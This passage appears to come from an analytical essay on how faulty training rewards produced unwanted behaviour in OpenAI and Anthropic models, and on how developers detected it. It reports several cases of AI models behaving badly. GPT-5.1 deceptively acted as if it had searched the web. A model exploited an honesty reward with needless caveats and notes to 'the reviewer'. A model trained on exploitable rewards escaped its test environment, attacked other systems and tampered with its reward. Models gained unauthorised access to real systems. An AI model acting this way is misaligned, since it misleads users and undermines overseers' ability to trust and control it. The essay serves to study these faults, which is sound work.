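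Separating these causes would require training versions of the model with and without each change. The changes listed in the longer post include the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, so a combination of them may have caused the fault. Testing every combination of these three would take eight versions. Neither post reports such an experiment.

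Afterwards, OpenAI began adding evaluations of flattery to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight, and it planned an early trial for volunteers. These measures all apply to the finished model. In its first post, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in the training signal. That may reduce flattery, but it still measures what users like, and people can be satisfied with a chatbot that makes them too dependent on it.

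### How a reward spread goblins

In its next investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI went further and identified a particular reward that had led its models to start mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until a larger rise followed with GPT-5.4.

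Most mentions of goblins were in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. These answers made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did.

The instructions alone could explain part of that difference. To find out whether the reward contributed, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets.

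OpenAI does not report the number of data sets or the size of the difference in scores. That percentage requires at least 21 data sets, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the data sets were independent, a reward unaffected by creatures would produce such a result by luck only about 1 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "a little goblin" with "a little fault" and scoring the answer again would have isolated the word's effect, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

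The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the instructions during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the instructions doubled from 10 to 20 per cent of answers, mentions without them might double from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

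The habit could also spread through training data, because developers use a model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in such examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. The old reward, the imitated examples or both could have caused this. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

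OpenAI could have compared the scores much earlier, since the comparison used only outputs that training had already produced. However, someone first had to suspect the word "goblin". A program could instead compare the scores for every word, but with 50,000 words and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would flag about 500 harmless ones for a person to sort through.

### A browser used as a calculator

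GPT-5.1 had another fault, which counting words would not have revealed. It used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. In a passage that the forum user Jayjader quotes, OpenAI blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. This behaviour accounted for most of the model's deception after release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined whether OpenAI could have found the calculator habit before releasing GPT-5.1. Their method takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit then searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. They applied the method to GPT-5.1 after its release and found that the audit would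 have exposed the habit.

The method was much less accurate at predicting how common the habit would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behave. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the habit at least once, a tester would need about 176,000 answers at the predicted rate but only about 8,500 at the actual rate.

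Simulated deployment exposes behaviour that a developer did not think to test for, which the fixed evaluations of GPT-4o could not do. But it requires a trained model, and a developer who finds the calculator habit still has to work out which reward caused it. Once OpenAI knew about the habit, it could add a direct test for it to the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the safety document published with the model. The test is mainly there to check that the new model is no worse than earlier ones.

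### Faults caught during training

Anthropic noticed a comparable fault before release. In February 2026, during training, Claude Mythos Preview kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the model had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy from before the model learned these habits, and changed the training environments. Scoring an honest answer with and without needless caveats might have exposed the faulty reward before training began.

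Before training, Anthropic reviews its environments (the tasks and whatever grades them) for rewards that a model could exploit and for conflicts between the instructions and the reward, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The review found many problems but missed others, and Anthropic has not measured how effective it is. The public version of the report leaves out some details to protect intellectual property.

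Anthropic also monitors what models do during training. In a test on known ways of exploiting rewards, one key component of this monitoring detected about 90 per cent of them often enough to class them as severe problems. Anthropic later clarified that the test did not cover the whole system. One exploit the component did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader, a language model, accepted it. A tester could check for this weakness in the grader without training a model, by giving it confident and hesitant versions of the same wrong answer.

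The report also discloses that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. Anthropic tries to prevent this because rewarding the reasoning may teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests, in a passage labelled as speculation, that a well-briefed auditor would probably have found the error by reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward. There is only a 0.02 per cent chance that 100 random samples would include no affected episode.

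During a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

To study the combined effect of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with exploitable rewards. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had not misbehaved to that degree before this training. This comparison provides stronger causal evidence than either of OpenAI's investigations, but it does not show how much any one reward contributed.

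### Faults that nobody reports

Developers can report only the faults they notice, and some are much easier to notice than others. Mentions of goblins stand out in an answer about software, but if the Nerdy reward had favoured the word "however", the habit could have spread in the same way without anyone complaining. Developers may also choose not to publish faults they find.

These accounts therefore cannot be used to estimate how often rewards are faulty or how often a check works. Either estimate would require a list of every reward a developer checked, including those that passed, and a record of which ones later caused trouble. Neither company provides this information in these accounts.

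Even a public failure may not be traceable to a fault in the reward. After models from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, the company investigated but could not identify a single root cause. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment that severe. Anthropic suspects that biased reasoning has become less common in its later models because of changes to its training environments. It offers some evidence for this but still calls it a hypothesis.
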